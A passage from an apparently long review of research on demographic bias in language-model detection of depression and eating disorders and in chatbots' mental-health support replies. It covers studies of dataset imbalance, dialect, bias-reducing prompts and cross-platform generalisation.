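A model trained on few people from a group can mistake their interests for symptoms. In *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics*, a follow-up on the same datasets, Aguirre and Dredze (2021) used software to sort the words in the tweets into topics. In the Multitask dataset, the topics associated with depression included the boy bands One Direction and 5 Seconds of Summer. Neither band has a clinical connection with depression, but a model trained on these users could treat a mention of either one as evidence of it.

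This seems to have happened most with men of color. About 95% of their talk about One Direction came from users the model misclassified, compared with 9% for White women and 2% for women of color. Multitask had fewer men of color than any other group, so a few fans could have produced this result.

Talk about mental health itself was typical of depressed users in the other three groups but not of depressed men of color. Aguirre and Dredze take this as a sign that the dataset had too few of these men to represent them. The result could also mean that depressed men of color say less about mental health in public.

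Dialect may have caused errors too. In CLPsych, 58% of the African American English written by women of color came from users whom the model misclassified. Aguirre and Dredze suspect that the model was trained on too little of this dialect and gave it too much weight. More examples would probably reduce the errors linked to both dialect and boy bands, because a model trained on many speakers of a dialect or fans of a band can learn that most of them are not depressed.

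The evidence on pronouns is harder to explain this way. Depressed people tend to use first-person pronouns more than others, and many detection models rely on this difference. In CLPsych, Aguirre and colleagues did not find it among people of color, and in Multitask they did not find it among men of color. However, failing to find a difference in a small group could be due to chance, and CLPsych's model still scored 0.76 for men of color, so it evidently used other signs.

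### Equal amounts of data from Black and White users

For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) recruited equal numbers of Black and White Americans, 868 in total, to rule out unequal numbers as an explanation. They matched the two groups by age and gender, and about three-quarters of the participants were women. Participants stated their own race, completed the PHQ-9 and agreed to share their Facebook status updates, so the study didn't need software to guess race or depression labels based on self-disclosure in posts.

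White participants with more severe depression used words such as "I" and "my" more often, but Black participants' use of these words was not related to severity. Black participants used them more overall than White participants, and their use varied about as much from person to person, so the lack of a link was not due to low variation.

The team also found 23 topics of negative emotion associated with depression in the whole sample. Five of them, including worthlessness, self-criticism and feeling like an outsider, were associated with depression in White participants but not in Black participants. The other 18 showed no significant difference by race.

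The team then trained models on similar amounts of text from each group to predict PHQ-9 scores. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |

Even the best of these models performed modestly. A correlation of 0.392 accounts for about 15% of the variation in scores, and one of 0.132 for less than 2%. A second set of models, built on the language model BERT, showed the same pattern with slightly lower correlations.

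The most informative result is the score of 0.126 for the model trained on Black users and tested on other Black users. If Black users had their own clear signs of depression, and this amount of data was enough to learn them, that model should have worked well. It worked no better than the model trained on White users. It also did slightly better for White users than for Black users, though with about 434 people in each group that difference could be chance.

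### Whether more data would help

Several explanations fit these results, and they have different implications for what data to collect. In the Penn Medicine news release *Depression in Black people goes unnoticed by AI models* (Otto, 2024), Rai suggested that models may need more data to learn the patterns in Black users' posts, or that stigma may keep signs of depression out of those posts. The paper adds that depression may not show in Black people's language at all, or may show in features the team did not measure, such as tone of voice. The PHQ-9 may also measure severity less accurately in one group, which would weaken every correlation for that group.

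| Explanation | Would more Facebook posts from Black users help? |
|---|---|
| The signs are more varied and take more examples to learn | Yes, and scores should rise as the number of participants grows |
| Stigma keeps people from showing distress in public | Not much, but posts from more private or anonymous places might |
| The signs are in speech or in other features of language | Only if researchers measure those features |
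| Depression has little effect on what people write | No, and screening would need another method, such as asking people directly |
| The questionnaire is less accurate for Black participants | No, because the study would need better measures of depression |

Researchers could easily test the first explanation by training on a quarter, half and all of the Black participants and checking whether the score is still rising. The stigma explanation matters most for online mental-health communities. Facebook posts usually reach friends and relatives, whereas people on Reddit can write under a pseudonym. If stigma is the main cause, a model might find more signs of depression in Black users' Reddit posts than in their Facebook posts. But a Reddit dataset would still lack the people who stay off the forums because of stigma.

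The pronoun result may have a cultural explanation. Rai and colleagues cite research suggesting that European Americans tend to see themselves as independent individuals, while Black Americans combine this view of the self with another. If so, "I" may mean something different in the two groups. A model would then need to learn different signs of distress for each group, and adding more people to one combined dataset might not be enough.

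### Why a model missed more women with anorexia

Models can also perform worse for a group that supplies most of the examples. In *Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa*, Solans Noguero, Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues (2023) trained models on a year of Spanish-language tweets from 177 users with signs of anorexia and 326 controls. Women made up 127 of the 177 cases, yet every type of model they tried was less accurate for women.

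The published miss rates for the main model are inconsistent. The abstract gives 8.2% for women and 0.5% for men, while the results table gives 13.6% and 1.2%. Both show a large gap, but its exact size means little because the cases included only 50 men, and 1.2% of 50 is less than one person.

Solans Noguero and colleagues think models miss anorexia more often in women because of what healthy people write. Women often discuss diets and their bodies whether or not they are ill, so tweets by women with anorexia resemble tweets by other women. Men seldom discuss these subjects, so a man who does stands out. If they are right, the amount of data from women is not the main problem. A larger sample might help a model learn subtler differences, but it would not remove the overlap.

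Training a separate model for each gender widened the gap between women and men. The women's model did worse for women than a model trained on everyone, which suggests that some of what the combined model learned from men also applied to women. Reweighting the training examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The labels may also have contributed. Five psychologists and psychiatrists classified the users by reading their tweets in English translation, and at least three had to agree on each user's final label. Four of the five matched the final labels better for men than for women. The labels for women were therefore probably less reliable, and a model trained on them would learn the clinicians' mistakes. None of these users were clinically assessed for the study, so the number of real cases that both the clinicians and the model missed is unknown.

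### An older neural network and GPT-4o-mini

A large language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, so it might need fewer examples from each group. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, tested this on the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, the set of interviews with veterans and Californian volunteers. They compared GPT-4o-mini with Mental-RoBERTa, an older and much smaller network that had been further trained on mental-health text. They fine-tuned Mental-RoBERTa on the interviews but gave GPT-4o-mini only instructions and, in the simplest version, one labelled example.

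The false-alarm rates below follow from the detection rates and balanced accuracy that Junias and colleagues report.

| Model | Group | Depressed people found | False alarms among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-RoBERTa | Men | 39% | 5% |
| Mental-RoBERTa | Women | 53% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Men | 74% | about 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Women | 81% | about 23% |

GPT-4o-mini halved the gender gap in detection from 14 percentage points to 7, partly by flagging far more people. Its false alarms were more common among men. The gap in balanced accuracy, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, grew from 6 points to 10. Junias and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini was less biased by gender, but their version of equalised odds compares only detection rates, not false alarms.

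In one attempt to make Mental-RoBERTa fairer, researchers retrained it with a penalty for unequal losses between racial groups. The retrained model identified about 98% or more of the depressed people in every group and came close to a perfect fairness score. But it also wrongly flagged roughly 85% of the people without depression, which made it nearly useless for screening.

In the original results, Mental-RoBERTa identified 71% of depressed White participants, 46% of depressed African American participants and none of the depressed Hispanic participants, but the data included only nine depressed African American people and three depressed Hispanic people. Results still differed by race with GPT-4o-mini, but balanced accuracy was highest for African American participants, at 0.84, compared with 0.69 for Hispanic and 0.66 for White participants. That accuracy is hard to reconcile with the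 idea that depression doesn't show in Black people's language, though the data came from spoken interviews about people's lives, which may reveal more than Facebook updates do.

### Whether the gaps have narrowed

In two larger studies from 2026, no group fared as badly relative to the others as women of color did in CLPsych or men of color did in Multitask. But the newer studies used different data, groups and measures, so they don't show that the gaps have narrowed. Developers have also released stronger models since.

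*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5 Mini, on interviews with 555 people about stressful experiences. Clinicians had separately assessed each person with a standard diagnostic interview, so the labels are much better than those in most social-media datasets.

All five models judged depression more accurately in men than in women, by 5 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini and 17 for LLaMA 3. They were also all 3 to 8 points less accurate on depression for non-White participants than for White participants. Results by race were less consistent for other conditions. On anxiety, GPT-5 Mini was right for 69% of White participants and 56% of non-White participants, while GPT-4.1 Mini was right for 71% of both groups.

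However, accuracy is a poor measure here. Only 14.6% of the participants had depression, so a model that never predicted depression would have been right about 85% of the time. The most accurate model, GPT-4.1 Mini, was right 86% of the time. If depression was rarer among the men in the study, as it is in the general population, a model that rarely predicted depression would look more accurate for men even if it missed the same share of depressed men and women.

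Zhu and colleagues also examined the short explanations that GPT-4.1 Mini gave for its answers. For people with post-traumatic stress disorder, the explanations contained more symptom words when the model missed the disorder (6.3 on average) than when it detected it (4.7). For anxiety, explanations of missed cases also had more words about coping and support. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model detected symptoms but gave them less weight when people seemed to be managing. If so, it might more often miss people from groups that value toughness or self-reliance, although the study did not test this.

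The word counts are weak evidence, though. In one sample explanation, the model reports no clear signs of low mood or hopelessness. Both terms are on the study's list of symptom words, so explanations of missed cases may score highly only because they name symptoms the model did not find. A model's explanation also may not reflect how it reached its answer.

### Who decides what counts as distress

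*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) studied 1,198 Reddit posts, taken not from mental-health forums but from subreddits for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. Paid raters from the relevant group, who knew which subreddit each post came from, judged whether the writer showed no distress, mild distress or at least moderate distress. Outsiders judged the same posts without knowing the source. The researchers treated the group's combined judgement as the correct answer, so an underestimate means that a model rated a post as less distressed than the group's own raters did, not that it missed a diagnosed illness.

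| Who judged the posts | Too much distress | Too little distress |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders (combined judgement) | 18% | 19% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 19% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 10% | 34% |
| Olmo-3 (open model) | 42% | 4% |

The group with the lowest agreement differed between models. Claude Opus 4 had its lowest agreement with the men's forum (an F1 score of 0.50) and its highest with the veterans' forum (0.67). Gemini 2.5 Pro had its highest with the men's forum (0.65) and its lowest with the women's (0.55). Typical scores for individual raters from the groups also ranged from 0.53 for the women's forum to 0.65 for the veterans' forum, so posts in some forums are probably harder to judge.

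The smaller open models overestimated distress in 40% to 42% of posts from the forums for women, non-binary people and veterans, but in only 27% of posts from the men's forum. They underestimated distress most often in the men's forum, at 12%. For the other three groups, the main risk was false alarms rather than missed distress. The language of a message can also matter. GPT-4o underestimated the severity of depression in 22% of cases in Chinese and 19% in English, according to *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026).

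The human judgements offer some evidence that people can miss distress in groups they don't belong to. In a random sample of 240 posts, fathers' odds of seeing distress in posts from the fathers' forum were about seven times those of outsiders, though this estimate is very uncertain (roughly 2 to 22). By contrast, veterans thought 63% of the posts from their forum asked for support, while outsiders thought 86% did. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction.

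Across the full set of posts, raters from a group matched that group's combined judgement only slightly more often than outsiders did (82.3% versus 80.5%). The raters from each group also knew where the posts came from, so their advantage may come from context rather than shared experience. But if fathers recognise distress that others overlook, a model trained on outsiders' labels would miss it too. Collecting more posts from fathers would not correct this, and a fairness test based on the same labels would not reveal it.

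## Whether chatbots give some people worse support

A chatbot can recognise that someone is in distress and still give them a worse reply than it would give someone else. To test for this, researchers send a chatbot versions of the same message that differ only in what they reveal about the writer's identity. If the replies differ consistently across many messages, the writer's identity probably caused the difference.

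### How the tests work

A typical test starts with a real post that does not mention the writer's race, religion or sexuality. Researchers add "I'm an immigrant" to one copy and "I'm White" to another, and leave a third unchanged. They score the chatbot's replies for qualities such as empathy, useful advice and safety, which includes whether the reply mentions a crisis line. There may be thousands of replies, so another language model usually does the scoring and a person checks a sample. The researchers compare the scores of the three versions of each post, so that differences between posts don't affect the result.

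People also reveal their identity without stating it, through a name, a dialect or a detail such as a visa application. The effect of these cues is harder to test, because changing the dialect changes the wording of the whole message, and a visa application may itself be stressful. The model may also fail to infer the identity from the cue.

People from different groups often write about different problems, so some researchers compare replies to real posts from each group. This comes closer to what users experience, but it can't separate the effect of a person's identity from the effect of what they wrote.

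### Similar safety, different explanations

Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, tested six models on 654 suicidal posts and 153 posts about loneliness from r/SuicideWatch, and on 500 self-harm posts from another dataset. Each post had 16 versions. Nine named a marginalised identity (gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled or immigrant) and four named a majority one (straight, cisgender, White or Christian). Two said only that the writer was a student or a teacher, and one added nothing. Each model answered every version under two sets of instructions, for a total of about 250,000 replies.

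When the instructions asked only for a helpful and empathetic assistant, the safety of the replies hardly depended on the user's identity. Each model recognised suicide risk and offered crisis resources at rates that differed by less than 2 percentage points between marginalised and majority identities. No model refused to engage with marginalised users more often than with majority users. The models differed from each other far more, with Phi-4-mini recognising the risk in 50% of its replies and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 96% to 98%.

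However, some models explained the distress differently. The team counted how often a reply suggested that the writer's identity was a cause of their distress when the post did not say so.

| Model and posts | Marginalised identity | Majority identity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, suicidal posts | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, self-harm posts | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, suicidal posts | 4.8% | 0.5% |
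| Qwen3.5-9B, self-harm posts | 8.9% | 0.2% |

GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and MedGemma had smaller gaps in the same direction, and Phi-4-mini almost never made such suggestions. In one pair of replies to a person worried about rent, the version for a White writer mentioned "financial worries". The version for an immigrant mentioned "your immigration status" instead, leaving out a problem the person had described.

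Immigrants received the most explanations of this kind, in 14% of Gemini's replies to suicidal posts and 34% of its replies to self-harm posts. Yet across all the models, fewer than 3% of replies to immigrants offered a resource specific to their identity, compared with 15% to 28% of replies to LGBTQ+ writers.

These explanations may be right. Immigration status can cause serious stress, and someone who begins a message with "I'm an immigrant" may well think it is relevant. But the same reasoning applies to "I'm a teacher", and the models treated being a student or teacher as a cause in at most 1.4% of replies. Goel and colleagues did not ask users how they felt about the replies, and some users might have found the guesses perceptive.

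*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (Callihoo, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ChatGPT 5.3. In March 2026, the researchers gave the model 50 questions from a counselling website. They sent each question three times, once unchanged, once with a statement that the writer was straight, and once with a statement that the writer was, for example, gay or transgender. ChatGPT never refused to answer, and its practical advice was broadly similar across the versions. But it mentioned the writer's identity in reply to 39 of the 50 LGBTQIA+ versions and only 2 of the 50 straight versions.

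The team sent each version three times and counted it if at least one reply mentioned identity, which makes the behaviour look more common than it is. If each reply had a 40% chance of mentioning identity, about 78% of questions, or 39 out of 50, would count. Coders judged the attention to identity unnecessary for nine questions. In one case, a chatbot told a man depressed by chronic pain not to isolate himself, "especially as a gay man".

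In the oddest reply, ChatGPT reassured a woman about being bisexual when she had asked whether the voices in her head could come from medication. She had never mentioned being bisexual, and this was the version of her question with no added identity. The team opened a new chat each time but used the app's default settings, so if ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was on, it could have carried the identity over.

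### A larger gap by body size

In a test about eating disorders, the safety of chatbots' responses differed depending on how the user was described. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) put short user biographies before 97 questions from an online pro-anorexia community. Each biography gave two of three details: race (White, Black or Asian), gender (male or female) and body mass index (low or high).

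Claude then graded the replies of three open models for seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging disordered eating or helping someone hide symptoms. For each kind, a reply earned two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high, and its score was its share of the 14 possible points. A reply with low risk for five kinds and high risk for two would score 71%.

Replies to people with a low BMI scored about 15 points higher for safety than replies to people with a high BMI in Gemma 4 and GLM-5.2, and 25 points higher in Qwen3.6. Women also received safer replies than men, and White users received safer replies than Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally below 5 points. The pattern fits a stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin White women. People with a high BMI can also have dangerous eating disorders, and the questions came from a community where restricting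 food is common.

Part of the BMI gap may come from the study's design. Some questions already mentioned the writer's weight or height, which could contradict the added biography. Claude's grading input also included the biographies, so its own bias about body size may have raised or lowered the scores. A clinician agreed with 74% of Claude's labels on 30 questions, but checked only replies to questions without a biography. Still, the gap was 15 to 25 points across all three models, much larger than the safety differences in Goel's study.

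Scores rose by 10 to 14 points when the biography mentioned an eating disorder, but that is little help to people who don't know they have one or don't want to say so.

### When identity is only implied

A chatbot that treats people equally when they state their race may treat them differently when their race is only implied. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of signalling that a user was Black or White: an explicit label, a first name, earlier conversations and dialect. For the dialect version, GPT-5 nano translated prompts into African American English and a native speaker reviewed the translations. The 14.8 million prompts asked for medical, salary or legal advice, where race should not affect the answer, and none were about emotional support.

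The kind of signal used to indicate a user's race affected the models' answers more than the race itself. The answers changed in almost the same way for Black and White users when the signal was of the same kind (a correlation of 0.98), but much less similarly for users of the same race when the signals were of different kinds (0.66). In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals pointed to opposite results about which race the model favoured. A test with only one signal would have given a different result from the majority of signals about a third of the time.

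Dialect could affect a model's answer even when the model did not connect the dialect with race. The open model OLMo 2 never guessed that a writer of African American English was Black, yet its answers to prompts in that dialect differed from its answers to standard English by 4% to 8% on average. Telling the model to ignore race might not change this difference, since the model may be responding to grammar or reading level.

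*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also found that stated identities, names and conversation histories changed models' answers in different ways. Goel's and Callihoo's results therefore apply to people who state their identity in the first sentence, but may not hold for people whose dialect or name only suggests it.

### GPT-4 and Reddit users

An earlier study, *Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024), made both kinds of comparison, using paired versions of the same post and real posts from different groups. The researchers collected 12,513 posts and 70,429 replies from 26 mental-health subreddits. They had GPT-4 answer posts in three roles: an ordinary social media user, a member of a mental-health forum and a clinician.

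First, two clinical psychologists rated replies to 50 posts without knowing which came from Reddit users and which from GPT-4 writing as a forum member. The table gives each psychologist's average scores. The first three scores run from 0 to 2 and the last from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Reddit replies | GPT-4 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth and concern | 0.23 / 0.50 | 0.86 / 1.11 |
| Understanding of the person's experience | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.75 / 0.93 |
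| Interest in finding out more | 0.27 / 0.05 | 0.43 / 0.43 |
| Encouragement to change | 2.08 / 2.31 | 3.08 / 3.13 |

GPT-4 did better on everything except understanding, where the results were mixed. Gabriel and colleagues suggest this was because it could not draw on its own experiences, as forum members do. The psychologists' agreement on empathy was only fair to moderate, and one found GPT-4 too direct.

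The team then looked for differences by race. In the paired test, they took 11 posts with no clues about the writer and added either a statement of the writer's identity ("I am a 32yo Black woman") or a hint, such as a mention of wearing natural hair. A classifier scored the empathy of each reply. GPT-4's average score ranged from 0.47 to 0.55 across the versions, compared with 0.53 for the original posts. Scores for replies by paid human workers varied more, from 0.34 to 0.54.

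On real posts, by contrast, GPT-4's replies were 2% to 15% less empathetic to writers it had classified as Black than to those it had classified as White or of unknown race (the abstract gives 2% to 13%). For writers classified as Asian, the gap was 5% to 17%. GPT-4 classified each writer's race from the text, and its labels matched a researcher's in 94% of a sample of 100 posts. Of the 878 posts, it classified 253 writers as Black, 58 as Asian, 47 as White and 520 as unknown.

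Reddit users' own replies had a similar gap. Replies to Black writers had an average empathy score of 0.447 and replies to Asian writers had 0.439, compared with 0.503 for replies to both White writers and those of unknown race.

Since GPT-4's responses hardly changed when only the identity changed, the gap for real posts probably comes mostly from what people wrote. The dataset included r/BlackMentalHealth, r/blackladies and r/blackmen, where members may raise subjects that rarely come up in r/Anxiety. The paired test was small, though, and could have missed a modest effect of race itself. The classifier may also be less accurate for some subjects. If GPT-4 does respond less warmly to problems that Black people write about more often, Black people get worse support even if their race has no direct effect.

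Gabriel and colleagues found no significant differences by age or gender. But replies can differ in style even when they are equally empathetic overall. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) gave four families of models descriptions of the same emotional experiences from people of different ages, genders and cultures. In one example, a woman from a Confucian culture received a reply that drew on her culture, while a man from an English-speaking country received one focused on solving the problem.

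### Demographic labels and judgements of distress

A demographic label can also change whether a model recognises distress. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested ten language models and four smaller BERT-type models on eight datasets, six of them from Reddit. The tasks included detecting stress, judging suicide risk and finding the cause of a problem. The team gave each post 60 labels, such as "a Black female youth" or "a person from Nigeria".

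They measured fairness by equalised odds. Every group had exactly the same posts, so any gap could come only from the group label or random variation. For GPT-4 without worked examples, the gap ranged from 10.1% for depression in cancer patients' emails to 38.8% for stress in Reddit posts. Models generally had larger gaps for religion and nationality than for gender and age. Larger language models tended to have smaller gaps, although some small BERT-type models had even smaller ones.

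In one example, a model judged that a post about money and a family argument showed stress, partly because of "the additional stressors of being Black, female, and young". This reasoning resembles the explanations in Goel's study, but here it also affected the model's decision. Some prompts may have encouraged such reasoning, since one worked example given to the models linked a woman's calm account of a colleague to the emphasis on harmony in Chinese culture.

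### Stigma towards some conditions

People with schizophrenia are scarce in many datasets, so chatbots might also serve them worse. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested this with 72 short descriptions of people who had depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only everyday troubles. They asked five models 14 questions about each person, including whether the model would work closely with the person and whether the person was likely to be violent. The questions came from a survey of the American public.

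GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75%, even when given instructions based on guidelines for therapists. Larger models were not clearly better. All the models except the smallest Llama showed significantly more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. None showed stigma towards people with everyday troubles.

A model's survey answers may not predict how it treats a user, so the team also tested replies to messages that suggested particular symptoms. GPT-4o and the largest Llama responded appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time. When someone wrote that they knew they were dead, none of the models told them they were alive. Replies to suicidal thoughts were appropriate about 80% of the time, and replies to mania almost always were. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately to 93% of the messages.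 The team used only two messages for each symptom, so the differences between symptoms may depend on the wording.

Lack of data does not explain this pattern well. Addiction forums are among the busiest, yet the models showed more stigma toward alcohol dependence than toward depression. People discuss bipolar disorder less than depression, yet the models handled mania, one of its signs, best. The stigma may come from attitudes common in all kinds of text. Moore and colleagues suggest that the failures with delusions may come from a tendency to agree with the user.

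### Prompts meant to reduce bias

A developer can change a chatbot's instructions without retraining it. Goel and colleagues worked with a clinician to write instructions for three levels of concern, covering how to acknowledge what a person says, check their immediate safety and help them find support. With these instructions, the share of replies that attributed distress to a marginalised identity fell from 1.9% to 0.3% for suicidal posts and from 3.6% to 0.8% for self-harm posts. The models also provided crisis resources in 93% to 100% of replies. But they engaged less with identity in general, which could be a loss for someone who wants to talk about their identity.

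Telling a model to consider a writer's identity may reduce gaps in empathy more than telling it to ignore identity. In Gabriel's study, GPT-4 still showed significantly less empathy towards Black writers when it was told not to use race, gender or age. The differences were no longer significant when it was told to use this information, but the sample had only 47 White writers, so the study could have missed a modest gap. GPT-3.5 still showed significant gaps under both instructions.

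Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested four prompts. The first told the model to disregard demographic details, and the second told it to consider how its judgement might change for someone from a different group. The third had it answer as a doctor from a particular group. The fourth, which told it to check its judgement for bias and adjust it if necessary, gave the smallest gap on every dataset they tested. The table shows GPT-4's equalised-odds gap with the first and fourth prompts.

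| Task | Original prompt | Disregard demographics | Check for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 38.2% | 35.4% | 31.6% |
| Risk factors in relationships | 32.4% | 30.3% | 28.2% |
| Aspects of wellbeing | 25.2% | 23.3% | 20.6% |

Accuracy did not fall, but most of the gap remained. Prompts can also increase bias. *Mental Health Equity in LLMs* (2025) reports that strategies to reduce bias brought one of Llama 4's bias scores close to zero but raised one of Jamba 1.6's from 0.344 to 0.520. The same study found that people who mentioned several marginalised identities at once often received replies that were vague or treated them as ill. A developer therefore needs to test a prompt on the model that will use it, and with combinations of identities.

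### How often users encounter biased replies

In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 articles from several fields and concluded that it remains unclear how likely bias is to occur in mental-health queries and how it affects users. Of the 29 empirical articles on chatbots as mental-health support, 18 tested replies to prepared messages and only two analysed conversations between patients and chatbots.

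The audits by Goel's team and by Wang and Chu's team came out in November 2026, after this review, but they have the same limitation. Both tested single replies to prepared messages. In a real conversation, a user could correct a chatbot that wrongly blamed their immigration status, or stop using it. Small differences in each reply might also add up over weeks, which these tests would not detect.

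### Can unequal replies be traced to forum data?

These studies show that models treat some people differently, but not that forum posts are the reason. Each part of a chatbot's development could plausibly contribute, and developers seldom provide the information needed to identify the cause. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, a review of 20 studies, found that researchers rarely disclosed where their training data came from.

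| Possible source | How it could lead to unequal replies |
|---|---|
| Forum posts and replies | Members may answer some groups less warmly, or often link an identity with distress |
| Other web text | News and research about discrimination often link marginalised identities with poor mental health |
| Example conversations for assistants | The examples may include helplines for LGBTQ+ people but none for immigrants |
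| Preference tuning | Raters may prefer replies that mention the user's identity |
| The chatbot's instructions | A request for empathy may encourage guesses about the person's life |

GPT-4's replies and Reddit users' replies had similar racial gaps. GPT-4 may have learned its gap from forums, or both may have reacted to the same differences in subject or style, since they were answering the same posts. The success of a new prompt also does not show that the old prompt caused the problem, because instructions can suppress a tendency that the model learned in training.

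Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested four models both with and without extra training on mental-health material, which allows a more direct comparison. These are the average equalised-odds gaps across their eight datasets.

| Original model | Version with mental-health training | Gap in original | Gap after training | Datasets where the gap fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | MentalBERT | 24.9% | 22.2% | 7 of 8 |
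| RoBERTa | MentalRoBERTa | 19.6% | 17.8% | 7 of 8 |
| Llama 2 7B | MentaLLaMA 7B | 26.0% | 29.3% | 2 of 8 |
| Llama 2 13B | MentaLLaMA 13B | 26.8% | 28.8% | 3 of 8 |

Training on mental-health text does not always make models less fair, since the gap shrank for the two BERT-type models among the four tested. Those two learned from unlabelled social media text, whereas the MentaLLaMA models learned from examples with instructions, so the type of training may matter more than the subject. None of the four comparisons included a model with the same amount of extra training on other text, which might have changed the gap just as much. The tests also measured how models judged posts rather than how they replied to people.

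Researchers could find the stage at which unequal replies appear by running the same paired test on published versions of an open model, such as OLMo, from several stages of training. If replies blaming distress on immigration status appeared only after preference tuning, raters' choices would be the most likely cause. If they already appeared after pretraining, the cause could be forum posts or any other web text.

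Separating those two would take the pretraining experiment proposed earlier, in which one model's data include forum text and the other's have an equal amount of other text instead. If the model with forum text attributed distress to identity in 6% of replies to immigrants and 1% of replies to White users, its gap would be 5 percentage points. If the other model's rates were 4% and 1%, its gap would be 3 points, and the forum text would account for the remaining 2. Researchers would have to train several copies of each model, because differences this small can arise by chance.

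Training a third model on the forum text, minus the threads that mention identity, would help explain the result. If its gap were also 3 points, the habit probably came from what members write about identity. If its gap stayed at 5, the forum's general way of replying would be a more likely cause. The answer could differ between base models, as the gains from training on COPES did.

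## How models fare on other platforms, in other languages and in clinics

Researchers usually test a detection model on posts kept out of its training data but drawn from the same collection. A model can classify these posts correctly by recognising one community's topics, vocabulary and habits of disclosure, even if it has learned little about illness. In that case, a high score is a poor guide to how the model would do on another platform, a few years later, in another language or with patients.

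### Shortcuts learned from a community

In an invented example, 70% of the posts in a depression forum and 2% of the comparison posts mention "meds". A model that flags every post with this word finds 70% of the depression posts and wrongly flags 2% of the others, and it does just as well on held-out posts. But on a website for students who have never had treatment, perhaps 5% of depressed people use the word, so the model misses the other 95%. In a diabetes forum, it might wrongly flag most posts. Real models combine thousands of clues, some of them genuine signs of depression, so they seldom fail this badly.

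Shortcuts can be hard to foresee. In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) re-examined CLPsych, the Twitter dataset of people who had disclosed a depression diagnosis. They found unusually many fan accounts for celebrities such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, and tweets announcing new followers, among the depressed users, and unusually many daily horoscopes among the controls. The fan accounts had some connection to the subject because people were discussing young celebrities' mental health, but follower counts and horoscopes have no clear clinical meaning.

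A model can also learn a real sign of depression but miss a more serious one. *DECK* (2022) describes 23 tests of depression classifiers trained on two Twitter datasets and one set of clinical interviews. The classifiers relied on first-person pronouns but failed to detect some other symptoms, including suicidal thoughts.

Deleting the most obvious words doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *MATCHA* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.8 million posts by 46,025 users of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. It found these users through Super-Topics, communities within Weibo, for seven conditions including depression, schizophrenia and autism. For each condition, it gathered posts from the community and from members' ordinary timelines.

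Models that predicted which group a user belonged to had an average F1 score of 0.953 with community posts and 0.842 with timeline posts. Explicit terms for a disorder or its treatment appeared in about 20% of community posts and 5% of timeline posts. Masking these terms lowered the scores by only 0.017 and 0.009, so the models could predict the group almost as well from the rest of the text.

Some of those clues may have nothing to do with illness. Jin and colleagues found their control users by searching for everyday words such as "breakfast", "shopping" and "hot pot", so a model could do well by recognising people who post about food. Users in the autism and ADHD groups wrote "he" and "she" more than the controls did, which may reflect parents writing about their children, so a model trained on these groups might partly be detecting parents.

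### Between platforms

*Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* (Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze, 2020) was an influential early test of transfer between platforms. Models trained to detect depression on one platform performed substantially worse on another. The published code covers five datasets: CLPsych and Multitask from Twitter, and SMHD and two lesser-known collections from Reddit.

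They also found confounding factors that can make a model look better than it is. The factors they examined included the number of training examples, the balance between depressed users and controls, and differences in when the posts were written. For example, if most of the depressed users' posts came from 2014 and most of the controls' from 2016, a model could separate the groups by the news events mentioned in the posts.

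A newer test also found large performance losses, but its design exaggerates them. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, fine-tuned four models on about 35,600 posts labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress, then tested the models on Reddit comments and tweets.

Their main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For depression, this is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person with depression higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table covers the three models that Pall and Yadav treat as independent of the test data.

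| Test data | Average length | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out posts | 118 words | 0.98–0.99 | 0.06 |
| Reddit comments | 14 words | 0.64–0.69 | 0.21–0.23 |
| Tweets | 19 words | 0.60–0.61 | 0.51–0.54 |

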